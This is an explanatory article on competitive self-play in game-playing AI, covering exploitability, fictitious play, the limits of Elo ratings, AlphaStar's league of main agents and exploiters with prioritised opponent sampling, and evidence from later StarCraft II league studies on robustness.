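# League training, exploiter agents and adversarial policies in competitive self-play

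## What is competitive self-play, and why can its winners still be beaten?

Competitive self-play trains a program to play a game by having it play against copies of itself. The program needs only the rules and a way to tell who won, not human opponents. The method goes back at least to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that IBM researchers built in 1992, and it later took AlphaZero to superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi. This history comes from DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced a system for the video game StarCraft II. Programs trained this way can be stronger than any human and still lose repeatedly to an otherwise weak opponent.

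Self-play trains a *policy*, the rule by which the player (the *agent*) chooses its actions. The policy is now usually a neural network, and it learns by *reinforcement learning*, which is trial and error on a very large scale. The agent plays many games and gets a number, the reward, at the end of each, say +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. An algorithm then adjusts the network so that moves which tended to lead to high rewards become more probable. The reward doesn't depend on how the agent won, so a win that relied on one silly habit of the opponent counts the same +1 as a win through deep understanding.

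An agent learns little from opponents it always beats, because every game ends in the same reward whatever it tries. A large part of self-play's appeal is that the agent's opponent, a copy of itself, is always about as good as it is. But self-play assumes that a new version that beats the last one also beats all the versions before it, as Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) explain in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. Self-play has done very well in chess and Go on that assumption, but the assumption is false in rock-paper-scissors.

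### Best responses, equilibrium and exploitability

Most of the games in this field are *zero-sum*, meaning one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. The *best response* to a policy is whichever policy scores highest against it. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies that are each a best response to the others, so no player gains by deviating alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy gets on average at least the *value* of the game, which is the result under perfect play, against any opponent. A policy's *exploitability* is how far its average result falls below that value against a best-responding opponent.

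In rock-paper-scissors, if a win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the value of the game is 0. A player who always throws rock has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, because paper beats it every time. A player who throws rock half the time and the other two a quarter each is also vulnerable to paper, which wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25. The equilibrium strategy is to choose at random, throwing each a third of the time, so that no opponent can gain anything on average.

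An equilibrium strategy is safe, but it doesn't necessarily win by a lot. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors only breaks even against a player who always throws rock. A match against a sound opponent can therefore hide most of a player's weakness. The team measured this in Leduc poker, a miniature poker game with six cards, where a near-equilibrium program beat a standard reinforcement-learning agent by 0.72 points a game. A best response would have won by about 2.4, which made the agent very slightly more exploitable than a player choosing moves at random.

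Exploitability is a coarse measure in chess and Go, where nothing is hidden and a game is won, lost or drawn. A superb chess program with one losing line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, if an opponent can steer the game into that line every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore look at how hard it is to find the winning response. Exploitability can't be computed exactly in practice anyway, because that would mean searching the whole game tree, and Go has around 10¹⁷⁰ decision points.

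### How self-play goes round in a circle

Suppose the first version of an agent always throws rock. The second version trains against the first, is rewarded for beating rock, and learns paper. The third trains against paper and learns scissors. The fourth trains against scissors and learns rock again. Exploitability stays at 1 throughout, even though each new version beats its predecessor 100% of the time and a chart of those results would look like unbroken progress. The fourth version also loses to the second, which the third had beaten.

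Such a cycle of results is called *non-transitivity*, and DeepMind calls the loss of old abilities *forgetting*. Rock-paper-scissors is a slightly unfair illustration, because players get no hint of their opponent's next move. In poker or StarCraft an agent does get hints, so one network could in principle learn to counter every strategy it has met. But a network reliably keeps a skill only while its training games require it. Once the current version stops using a strategy, games against that version no longer include it, and later updates can overwrite what the network learned about countering it.

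Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, found that agents trained with the reinforcement-learning algorithm DQN stayed highly exploitable in Leduc poker. The average of everything the agents had played did not approach equilibrium either. One reason was that DQN cannot learn to mix its moves at random, as poker requires. Heinrich and Silver also blamed the training data, which covered only the narrow range of situations that the agents' current policies led to. Even algorithms that can mix their moves generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically in plain self-play, according to Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*.

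### Playing against the average of the past

The classic remedy is *fictitious play*, which George W. Brown described in 1951. In each round, each player plays a best response to the average of the opponent's past play. Robinson (1951) proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* that the exploitability of the players' average strategies shrinks towards zero in any finite two-player zero-sum game.

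In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players open with rock. Paper beats rock, so they switch to paper for three rounds, until their past play contains enough paper for scissors to do better. They then play scissors for five rounds, rock for seven, paper for nine, and so on. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the exact counts. After 9 rounds, each player has played rock once, paper 3 times and scissors 5 times, and a best response to that mixture gains about 0.22 points a game. After 900 rounds, the counts are 280, 300 and 320, and the best response gains 0.022. The players still cycle through the three moves, but the old moves stay in the average, so each cycle shifts it less than the one before, and it approaches one third for each move.

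Only the average of a player's past strategies becomes safe. The latest strategy is still pure rock, paper or scissors, and as exploitable as ever, so to benefit, a player has to draw one of its past strategies at random before each game. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) identifies games with a whole region of equilibria where the average keeps oscillating forever, though the guarantee on exploitability still holds.

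### Why a neural network does not inherit the guarantee

Robinson's theorem concerns exact best responses, an exact average and unlimited time. Real training has to make do with less on every count.

Fictitious play can converge very slowly. In rock-paper-scissors, cutting exploitability tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play always converges at least that fast, but Wang disproved this with a ten-action game in which a tenfold cut takes about a thousand times as many rounds. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) construct, for every whole number k from 2 upwards, a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions in which exploitability shrinks only in proportion to 1 over the k-th root of the number of rounds. At k = 8, the game has 76 actions, and a tenfold cut takes about a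 hundred million times as many rounds. They designed these games to be slow, so the result does not show that Go or StarCraft behaves like them, but it does rule out any general guarantee of reasonable speed.

Finding the best responses is a bigger problem. In *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015) turned Brown's procedure into a machine-learning method, *fictitious self-play*, which uses reinforcement learning in place of an exact best response. Each round then requires solving a whole reinforcement-learning problem, which takes a lot of computation, and the response it finds may be good but not the best one. If the learner never discovers a weakness in a policy, no strategy that exploits it enters the average, and nothing in later training pushes the policy to correct it. This can happen in Go, where there are too many strategies to check, but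 not in rock-paper-scissors, where there are only three actions.

The average is approximate too. Heinrich and Silver trained a second network to imitate the agent's past behaviour. More recent systems often keep the old versions and pick one as the opponent, each with equal probability, as *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes. These approximations can work quite well. Heinrich and Silver's agent got its exploitability in Leduc poker down to 0.06. In Limit Texas Hold'em, a full-sized poker game, it lost to three top programs by between 14 and 52 thousandths of a big blind (the standard forced bet) per hand, while a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths.

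There is also evidence that averaging does not always improve on ordinary self-play. Rudolph and colleagues carried out about 7,000 training runs on five games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. Ordinary algorithms in self-play did as well as the descendants of fictitious play or better. Their settings probably matter a lot, because the algorithms had a fairly strong incentive to keep the policy random and limits on how far it could move in one update, both of which should reduce cycling between strategies. The results suggest that self-play with suitable settings does not have to cycle, but they are weak evidence about games the size of StarCraft, since four of the five games are closely related and the runs were short.

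### What an Elo rating leaves out

In large games, where nobody can compute exploitability, developers mostly fall back on match results. The usual summary is the *Elo rating*, a system from chess that gives each player a single number. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the system puts the first player's chance of winning at

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

which comes to 76% for a lead of 200 points and 91% for a lead of 400. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was a surprise.

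A single rating per player can't always capture how players fare against each other. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. Ratings that fit the first two results would give A only a 57% chance against C. Ratings are much less accurate when A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A, because no ranking of the players is consistent with all three results.

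In a hypothetical example, a Champion always beats a Regular, the Regular always beats a Specialist, and the Specialist always beats the Champion. The Specialist rarely plays. The last column of the table gives the forecasts from the Elo ratings that best fit these results.

| Pairing | Games | What happens | Elo forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champion v Regular | 98 | Champion wins all | Champion wins 98% |
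| Champion v Specialist | 2 | Specialist wins both | Champion wins 88% |
| Regular v Specialist | 2 | Regular wins both | Specialist wins 88% |

The Champion wins 98 of its 100 games and ends up about 695 points above the Regular, with the Specialist halfway between them. These ratings imply that the Champion should beat the Specialist seven times in eight, but it never will. If all three pairs play equally often instead, the three players get identical ratings, although none of them has changed. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that, in general, when players' true win rates do not fit a single scale of strength, their long-run ratings depend on who plays whom.

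The same split appears in real training. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, found that plain self-play produced agents with high Elo ratings that were more likely to lose to some of their own past versions. Better statistics help a little. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) proposes rating each player with several numbers, which can represent cycles, and averaging results with opponents weighted by an equilibrium among them. But any such method uses only games already played, so it cannot find a Specialist that is not in the pool.

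An *exploiter* is an agent trained to beat particular opponents, whether or not it plays well against anyone else. Some exploiters train in a *league*, a population of training agents and frozen past versions that supplies the opponents for training. There they expose flaws in the *main agent*, the one intended for final use, while it can still learn from its defeats. AlphaStar is the best-known example. Researchers can also freeze a finished agent, called the *victim*, and train an *adversarial policy* to beat it using only legal moves. This is in one respect easier than self-play, because the victim never changes. The adversary can treat it as part of the environment, and the two can't cycle through strategies that beat each other. Adversaries that are otherwise weak at Go have beaten superhuman Go programs this way.

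## How does AlphaStar's league train agents to exploit other agents?

AlphaStar's league consists of twelve neural networks in training and a growing collection of their frozen copies. All twelve get the same reward for winning, and none gets a bonus for exposing a weakness. Vinyals and colleagues explain that the types of agent differ mainly in which opponents they play, when they add a frozen copy to the league, and how often they go back to their starting point. An exploiter can often beat its assigned opponents by finding something they handle badly.

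In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, put up buildings and raise armies to destroy each other's buildings. A game takes about ten minutes and thousands of actions, with roughly 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. Each player sees only the parts of the map near their own units. Each plays one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and need different strategies. Many strategies beat one another in cycles, so the game is prone to the problems of plain self-play.

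### Starting from human play

Trial and error alone works poorly in StarCraft. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units might do better in the long run with flying units. But if it builds a few before it knows how to use them, it loses more often, so training steers it back to ground units. The AlphaStar team therefore began by training one network per race to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games by the top 22% of players. These networks played better than about 84% of ranked humans, and every agent in the league starts as a copy of one of them.

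Human play continues to influence the agents after that. Training penalizes each agent when its choice of actions drifts from the imitator's. The main agents also play many games with an assigned human strategy, which includes the first 20 buildings and units from a recorded game, and they can earn extra reward for following it. The exploiters get no assigned strategies but are still subject to the penalty, which probably makes them better at finding weaknesses that a human opponent might use than very strange ones.

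### The three types of agent

Each race has one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. They trained for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's AI chips, with 16,000 games running at once for every agent. The frozen copies, which the team calls *players*, numbered almost 900 by the end. A central program estimates how often each agent beats each player and uses the estimates to arrange matches. Vinyals and colleagues give these rules:

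| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in training | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Opponents | 35% self-play; 50% all past players, by PFSP; 15% forgotten players and past main exploiters, by PFSP | Current main agents, or their past copies if it rarely wins | All past players, by PFSP |
| Adds a frozen copy | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
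| Returns to the human-imitating start | Never | After every copy | With 25% probability after each copy |

PFSP is *prioritised fictitious self-play*, a way of choosing past opponents by how often they beat the learner.

A main agent improves quickly through self-play against the latest main agents of all three races, including itself, while games against past players guard against forgetting. The remaining 15% of its games are against past main exploiters that still beat it and old copies of main agents that it can no longer beat. To choose these opponents, DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, an open-source version of the league, first looks for a past main exploiter that beats the agent by a wide margin, then for an old copy of a main agent that the agent fails to beat reliably. If it finds neither, the agent plays an extra self-play game.

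The main exploiter has the narrower job of beating the current main agents. Early on this can be too hard, because an imitator may lose to a well-trained main agent almost every time and learn nothing. If the exploiter's chance of winning is below 20%, it plays half its games against older copies of the main agents, facing those near its own level more often. Implementations of this rule vary. *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a scaled-down league, built from DeepMind's paper and pseudocode, in which a main exploiter switches to older copies whenever its win rate is 10% or less.

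League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. They play against past main agents and past exploiters. No main exploiter trains against league exploiters, so their strategies can have serious flaws.

A rough calculation suggests that most exploiters joined the league because they hit the time limit, not because they reached a 70% win rate against all their targets. A main agent's fortieth copy joined on day 20, so 2 billion steps took about half a day. At that pace, if every exploiter had always run out of time, the league would have gained about 920 players in 44 days: 88 from each main agent and league exploiter, and 44 from each main exploiter. The actual total was almost 900. A frozen exploiter that missed the 70% threshold could still be useful, for instance if it beat one of the three main agents most of the time.

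### Choosing opponents by how hard they are

Ordinary fictitious self-play draws past players with equal probability. After a few weeks of training, many of them are so weak that the agent wins nearly every game and learns very little. PFSP gives each past player a priority instead. When agent A is learning, the probability that its next opponent is B is

P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C),

where x_B is A's estimated win rate against B, the sum runs over all candidate opponents C, and f is a function that turns a win rate into a priority. AlphaStar uses two such functions:

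f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p

f_var(x) = x(1 − x)

The default is f_hard, which favours the opponents that A has most trouble with. The positive exponent p controls how strongly it favours them. When p is close to 0, the draw is nearly uniform, and when p is large, A plays almost every game against the hardest opponent. Liu and colleagues and DI-engine both use p = 2 for the main agents.

For example, suppose A has three past opponents and beats them 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. With p = 2, their priorities are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.9² = 0.81, which add up to 1.07. Each opponent's share of the games is its priority divided by 1.07.

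| A's win rate against the opponent | Uniform | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 76% | 21% |

The last column uses f_var, which favours opponents at A's own level. By contrast, f_hard can waste games on opponents that are much too strong, and the agent learns as little from them as from very weak ones. The league uses f_var for main exploiters and for struggling main agents.

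Uniform sampling, where the agent meets all past players equally often, trains it to maximise its *average* win rate, while f_hard, which mostly picks its hardest opponents, trains it towards something closer to maximising its *lowest* win rate, which game theorists call max–min optimisation. The difference matters when a strong counter-strategy is rare. Suppose a league has 100 past players, and the main agent beats 99 of them 90% of the time but beats the last one, an exploiter, only 10% of the time. Under uniform sampling, only 1% of its games are against the exploiter. Learning to beat the exploiter 90% of the time would raise the agent's average win rate by only 0.8 points. If doing so also lowered its win rate against each of the other 99 players by one point, the average would fall overall, so training would favour leaving the weakness unfixed.

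With f_hard and p = 2, the 99 ordinary players have a combined priority of 0.99 and the exploiter has 0.81, so the exploiter supplies 45% of the games. The agent now gains a lot by learning to beat the exploiter. As it improves, the exploiter's share falls to 20% when they are evenly matched and to 1% when the agent wins 90% of the time. The share rises again if the agent forgets what it learned. However, f_hard gives no games to a player that the agent always beats, so forgetting could go unnoticed. To address this, the AlphaStar team ran separate evaluation games that kept the win-rate estimates up to date for the whole league.

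PFSP only approximates max–min. It spreads games over several difficult opponents, which is probably wise, since an agent that trained against only its worst opponent could forget how to beat the others. More importantly, the minimum is taken only over players already in the league, so PFSP can't prioritize a strategy that no player uses.

Researchers still use PFSP widely, often without exploiters. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a way to avoid wasting games on past versions that are too weak or too strong. In *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a fighting game, the agent plays 80% of its games against its current self and the rest against its past copies. Its PFSP exponent is ½, which would split the games in the example above into 16%, 36% and 48%, much closer to uniform. *Constrained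 Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) uses PFSP to choose opponents from the learner's past copies and one other fixed agent. These set-ups need much less compute than a league, but the agent faces only strategies that come from its own training or from a few outside opponents.

### From one agent's exploit to another's training data

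AlphaStar's exploiters add strategies that the league is missing. Suppose the main agents defend badly against a cannon rush, in which a Protoss player builds gun turrets next to the opponent's base in the first minutes of the game. The league would then work roughly as follows.

1. A main exploiter, newly reset to the imitator, plays the current main agents. It tries various human openings, and the cannon rush wins more often than the rest. Reinforcement learning makes the rush more frequent and improves its execution.
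2. The exploiter reaches 70% against all three main agents, or runs out of time, and a frozen copy of it joins the league.
3. The main agents do badly against the copy, so PFSP gives it a high priority. It can appear both in the 50% of games against all past players and in the 15% set aside for known problems.
4. The main agents lose many games to the rush and learn to stop it. Their win rate against the copy rises, and they play it less.
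5. The exploiter has meanwhile gone back to the imitator. As the main agents get better at stopping the rush, it has to find something else to win.

The main agents train only against frozen copies of an exploiter, while the exploiter trains against the live main agents. This gives the exploiter time to develop an exploit before the main agents can train against it, although their other games may happen to teach them a defence. In plain self-play, a half-developed strategy has to win against an opponent that is adapting to it from the start.

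The exploiters also help keep difficult strategies in use. In October 2019, DeepMind illustrated this with three StarCraft units, the Void Ray, the Stalker and the Immortal, which it treated as a version of rock-paper-scissors. Some strategies are easier to improve than others, and plain reinforcement learning concentrates on the easy ones. The agent practises the others less, gets worse at them, and so uses them even less, until a good strategy can drop out of training. An exploiter can bring it back if the strategy works against the current main agent, which then has to learn to counter it.

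DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who help someone improve at StarCraft by playing particular strategies against them. The friends are trying to expose the learner's weaknesses, not to become the best players in the world. By this analogy, a league in which every agent tries to beat everyone would lack agents that specialise in finding one player's flaws.

The comparison to a friend who wants the learner to improve fits a main exploiter's effect on the main agent, but not its incentives. The exploiter is rewarded only for winning, so it does worse when the main agent fixes a flaw. It helps because the designers put its frozen copies among the main agent's opponents and keep only the main agent for use at the end. Without those two decisions, the same training would only produce an agent that is good at beating the main agent.

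### Why exploiters start again

A main exploiter that kept all its training could gradually become another main agent. Each time the main agents learned to counter its exploit, it would add another, until it had to be good at most of the game to win. Resetting it prevents this because each new attempt starts from an imitator that can play many human strategies, and it can specialise in any of them without having to keep what the last attempt learned. League exploiters reset only a quarter of the time, probably because they have to beat a much larger set of opponents and need longer to train.

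The results of games within the league fit this account. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones and the exploiters, while the exploiters beat one another in rock-paper-scissors cycles. Vinyals and colleagues counted these cycles, defined as groups of three players in which each beats the next at least 70% of the time. About 3 million cycles included at least one exploiter, and about 200 included only main agents. Exploiters made up most of the league, but this explains very little of the difference. If the estimate of each agent's copies above is right, groups of three with at least one exploiter were only about 40 times as common as groups with none.

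Each reset returns a main exploiter to the same imitator while the main agents keep improving, so it has more catching up to do each time before it can find a weakness. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, rebuilt AlphaStar's league at Tencent and found that the exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent or the league. They suspected that freely searching all possible strategies had become too difficult, and added two kinds of exploiter with narrower tasks. An *exploitative* exploiter resets to the latest main agent and practises one of that agent's most successful strategies, looking for weaknesses in how its opponents control their units. An *explorative* exploiter resets to the imitator and learns a human strategy that the main agent carries out poorly. Both train only on their assigned strategy until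 their next reset.

In *Minimax Exploiter*, Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024) instead tried to speed up the exploiter's learning. An ordinary exploiter often gets no reward until the game ends, and must then work out which actions mattered. Their exploiter also uses the main agent's estimate of how well the main agent is doing. After each action, the exploiter loses a little reward, and it loses more when that estimate is higher. They found that this exploiter learned faster than a standard one in Connect 4, even though its opponent's estimates were often poor. In a boxing video game, it beat an exploiter rewarded only for winning or losing, but did worse than one that got a point for every punch landed. The exploiter's reward still includes the actual result because the estimates can be misleading: a main agent with a blind spot may rate a losing position highly.

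### Where the league came from

The league's closest ancestor is *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced at DeepMind. They had found that agents which learn together can become too specialised in playing with one another and do badly with anyone else. PSRO therefore trains each new policy against a mixture of earlier ones:

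1. Give each side one policy, which plays at random.
2. Play the two sides' policies against each other and record the average results in a table.
3. Use the table to assign each policy a probability.
4. For each side, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn with those probabilities. This is an approximate best response to the mixture.
5. Add the new policies to the collection and return to step 2.

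Several older methods differ only in step 3. If every past policy gets an equal probability, the loop is fictitious play. If the newest policy gets a probability of 1, each new policy learns to beat only the last one, and in rock-paper-scissors the loop cycles forever. If the probabilities are a Nash equilibrium of the table, the loop is the *double oracle* algorithm. Starting from rock, double oracle adds paper, then scissors, and then finds the equilibrium of one third each, which fictitious play only approaches over hundreds of rounds. With exact best responses, double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game. But it may have to add every strategy in the game first, as it does in rock-paper-scissors, and StarCraft has far too many strategies for that.

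Lanctot and colleagues also wanted new policies to cope with unfamiliar opponents. A best response to an equilibrium learns only about situations that the equilibrium strategies lead to, and may play badly elsewhere, so the researchers gave every policy in the collection at least a small chance of being the opponent. Each new policy also started from scratch and took a long time to relearn the basics. To address this, they trained a fixed number of policies in parallel, each against copies of those at its own level and below. AlphaStar's main agents avoid this relearning by never resetting, and its exploiters at least start from a competent imitator.

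*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* treats PFSP as another way of carrying out step 3. PFSP needs much less information than computing an equilibrium, because a player's priority depends only on its results against the learner. A specialist that beats the main agent therefore still gets plenty of games, even if it loses to everyone else. The league also gives different agents different mixtures of opponents, so that some train for general strength and others look for flaws. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) later changed step 4 by generating the policies with large language models.

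The first version of the league, which DeepMind announced in January 2019, had no fixed types of agent. It ran for 14 days and covered only games between two Protoss players on a single map. New competitors branched off from existing ones, and the originals stayed in the league as frozen opponents. DeepMind gave each competitor its own learning objective, which could change during training. One competitor might have to beat a particular rival, which in effect made it an exploiter, while another might have to beat a range of rivals while building more of a certain unit. Risky early attacks, including cannon rushes, were popular at first, but later competitors learned to defeat them.

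This version beat two professional players 5–0 each. DeepMind used a different agent in each game of a match, drawn from a Nash equilibrium of the league, the mixture of competitors that was hardest to exploit. The October version replaced the individual objectives with the three agent types and their fixed rules, and started every agent from human imitation instead of from agents left over from earlier experiments. For each race, it produced a single main agent meant to beat everyone on its own.

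## Do built-in exploiters make the main agent harder to beat?

Exploiters made AlphaStar's main agents stronger against a fixed set of test opponents, and probably less likely to lose to unusual strategies. Whether they protect an agent from a new opponent trained specifically to beat it is less clear. Only two of the studies below tested this directly, one with a league and one with a simpler population of opponents. In both, the new opponents won more often than they lost after enough training.

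### AlphaStar with and without exploiters

The main evidence in favour of exploiters comes from *ablations*, experiments that retrain a system with some part left out. The full league took 44 days to train, so Vinyals and colleagues ran these experiments with only Protoss against Protoss, on one map. They trained for 10 billion steps, compared with about 190 billion for a main agent in the full league. They began with a league of main agents alone, which played half their games in self-play and half against past players chosen by PFSP. They then added main exploiters, and finally league exploiters.

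| League | Main agents' Elo | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| Main agents and both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

The Elo ratings come from games against a fixed set of opponents. Some followed particular human strategies, and the others were early main agents and league exploiters from the full league. Together, the two kinds of exploiter added 284 points. The team's rating formula uses base e, while the chess formula uses base 10, so a 284-point lead means winning about 67% of games, compared with 84% in chess.

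*Relative population performance* compares two whole leagues. Every agent in one league plays every agent in the other, producing a table of win rates. A Nash equilibrium of that table gives each league's best mixture of agents, and the measure is the first league's expected win rate when both leagues use those mixtures. Equally good leagues score 50%.

This measure can rise even if the main agent does not improve. Suppose one league contains only rock and paper, and another contains rock, paper and scissors. The larger league scores 67% against the smaller one by playing paper two-thirds of the time and scissors one-third. It wins because it has an extra strategy, although its rock and paper players are no better. Similarly, part of the rise from 6% to 62% may come from the exploiters themselves. The Elo ratings cover only the main agents, so they are better evidence that the main agents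 improved.

Human data made a much bigger difference than exploiters did. In the same setting, an agent trained without human data reached only 149 points, below the 418 of StarCraft's built-in "very easy" opponent. With human data, the main agents reached 1,540 before any exploiter joined the league.

### Strength and forgetting

Vinyals and colleagues also compared ways of choosing opponents, again in leagues of main agents only. They measured forgetting by taking an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaging it over training.

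| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Past players, with equal probability | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past players, by PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

Agents trained only by self-play were nearly as strong as those trained on a mixture of self-play and games against past players, but they typically lost more than half their games against at least one of their own past versions. Agents trained only on past players forgot much less but were a lot weaker. The mixture kept most of the benefits of both. A developer who looked only at Elo would probably think the choice between self-play and the mixture hardly mattered, because the gap was 21 points.

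Doing well against past versions is still a fairly weak test, because the agent or its predecessors have already played those opponents. Exploiters are supposed to help the main agents against strategies they have not met.

### Signs of robustness in the full league

The main exploiters in the full league became less successful over the 44 days. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. But the exploiters may also have become worse at finding weaknesses, since each successive reset left them further behind the main agents.

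Huang and colleagues designed narrower exploiters to counter this decline. Some of them stayed evenly matched with the main agent throughout, even though this main agent was stronger than the one in the team's copy of AlphaStar's league. This suggests that a main agent can still have weaknesses after ordinary exploiters stop finding them. The evidence is not conclusive, because some of the new exploiters started as copies of the main agent, which makes an even match less surprising.

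Vinyals and colleagues also tested the main agents against 17 strategies they had chosen by hand, including a cannon rush and early flying units. They trained opponents to play these strategies in a separate set-up without exploiters, and kept these opponents out of the main league. As training went on, the main agents beat a growing share of the opponents, where beating one meant winning more than 80 of 160 games.

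This is better evidence of robustness, because the main agents had never trained against these opponents. But the opponents had learned to follow particular human strategies and had not trained against AlphaStar's main agents, so they could expose a weakness only if one of the 17 strategies happened to exploit it.

### Games against people

The finished agents also played on Battle.net, StarCraft II's official matchmaking system. They played 30 games with each race and won 61 of the 90. Their ratings put them above 99.8% of ranked players on the European server, compared with 84% for the agents trained only to imitate humans. Reinforcement learning in the league clearly added a lot, but the team did not enter a version trained without exploiters, so it is impossible to tell from the ratings how much of the gain came from the exploiters.

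The conditions also made it difficult for people to exploit AlphaStar. It played under anonymous accounts, so opponents had little chance to study it and plan against it. The team stopped an earlier round of games after the account lost its anonymity, and later spread the final games over several accounts, partly to avoid identification. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that games played under these conditions do not directly measure how vulnerable AlphaStar would be to people who played it repeatedly.

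The first version of AlphaStar might have been vulnerable. After it had beaten two professionals, a prototype that had to view the game through a limited camera lost a follow-up game to one of them, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. This was only one game, and the camera was new to the agent, but MaNa's five earlier games against related agents may have helped him.

Recordings of AlphaStar's Battle.net games show more specific weaknesses. Huang and colleagues found that players in Grandmaster, the top tier, easily beat it with some uncommon strategies, such as the cannon rush. They think this happened because AlphaStar rarely scouted to see what its opponent was building. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem in the final version of AlphaStar. When an opponent's worker disappeared from view and did not come back, AlphaStar tended to ignore it, and then lost to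 an early attack that used workers and defensive buildings.

The cannon rush is an especially awkward example because the team had included it among the 17 test strategies. If the final agents were still losing to it, they had a weakness that their designers already knew to look for. But the recordings also include games by the imitation-only and half-trained agents, so some of the losses may be theirs.

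### When the league is smaller

Han and colleagues at Tencent tried to reproduce AlphaStar's league with much less computing power. They used 288 graphics processors and trained only Zerg against Zerg on one map, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. Within five days, the agents were mainly building the same five kinds of unit and had gradually stopped building the others. An earlier 20-day run with a different network had ended in much the same way.

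The exploiters probably trained too slowly. In AlphaStar's league, a main exploiter had about a day to find a weakness before being reset. At Tencent's training speed, the same number of training steps would have taken more than ten days, so the league would have gained very few exploiters. Han and colleagues tried shorter training periods, but the exploiters remained too weak to challenge the main agent and fell further behind as it improved.

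The choice of race may also explain some of the lost variety. In its recorded games of Zerg against Zerg, AlphaStar itself used only four kinds of unit apart from workers. Using few kinds of unit may be a good way to play that match-up.

To make the league more varied, Han and colleagues replaced the league exploiters with three new kinds of exploiter. One kind started from networks that imitated a particular human strategy, such as an early attack with workers. The other two could continue from earlier exploiters, so they didn't have to catch up from the beginning each time. Agents in this league used a much wider range of units. After about a month of training, the league's main agent beat two players from the Master tier, just below Grandmaster, by 5–0 and 4–1.

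Training against the new exploiters also gave the main agent at least one bad habit. For a while, it built anti-aircraft defences whenever an opponent walled off its base, even before it had seen any flying units. A strong exploiter in the league at that time would build a wall and then quickly attack from the air. The defences made sense against that exploiter but would be wasted against an opponent who built a wall for another reason. Training against exploiters can therefore make an agent overreact to a few strong opponents, especially in a small league.

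### Giving exploiters a specific goal

Han and colleagues compared the variety of units in their leagues, but not how easy the main agents were to exploit. Huang and colleagues measured robustness in their own league, ROA-Star. Besides the exploiters with assigned strategies, ROA-Star's other new feature is a network that its agents use to predict what the opponent is building. The agents earn extra reward for scouting that improves the prediction.

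To separate the effects of these changes, the team trained several leagues for five days with the same computing power. They then looked at each main agent's lowest win rate against any other main agent.

| League | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|
| Copy of AlphaStar's league | 6% |
| Copy, with randomly chosen strategies for exploiters | 12% |
| Copy, with opponent prediction | 19% |
| Copy, with deliberately chosen strategies for exploiters | 21% |
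| ROA-Star: deliberately chosen strategies and opponent prediction | 50% |

Assigning strategies deliberately helped more than assigning them at random, which supports the idea that the exploiters needed direction. But opponent prediction alone helped almost as much, and combining it with deliberate assignment worked far better than either change alone. This makes sense in a game with hidden information, because a main agent that has practiced against an exploiter's cannon rush still has to notice the rush in time to respond.

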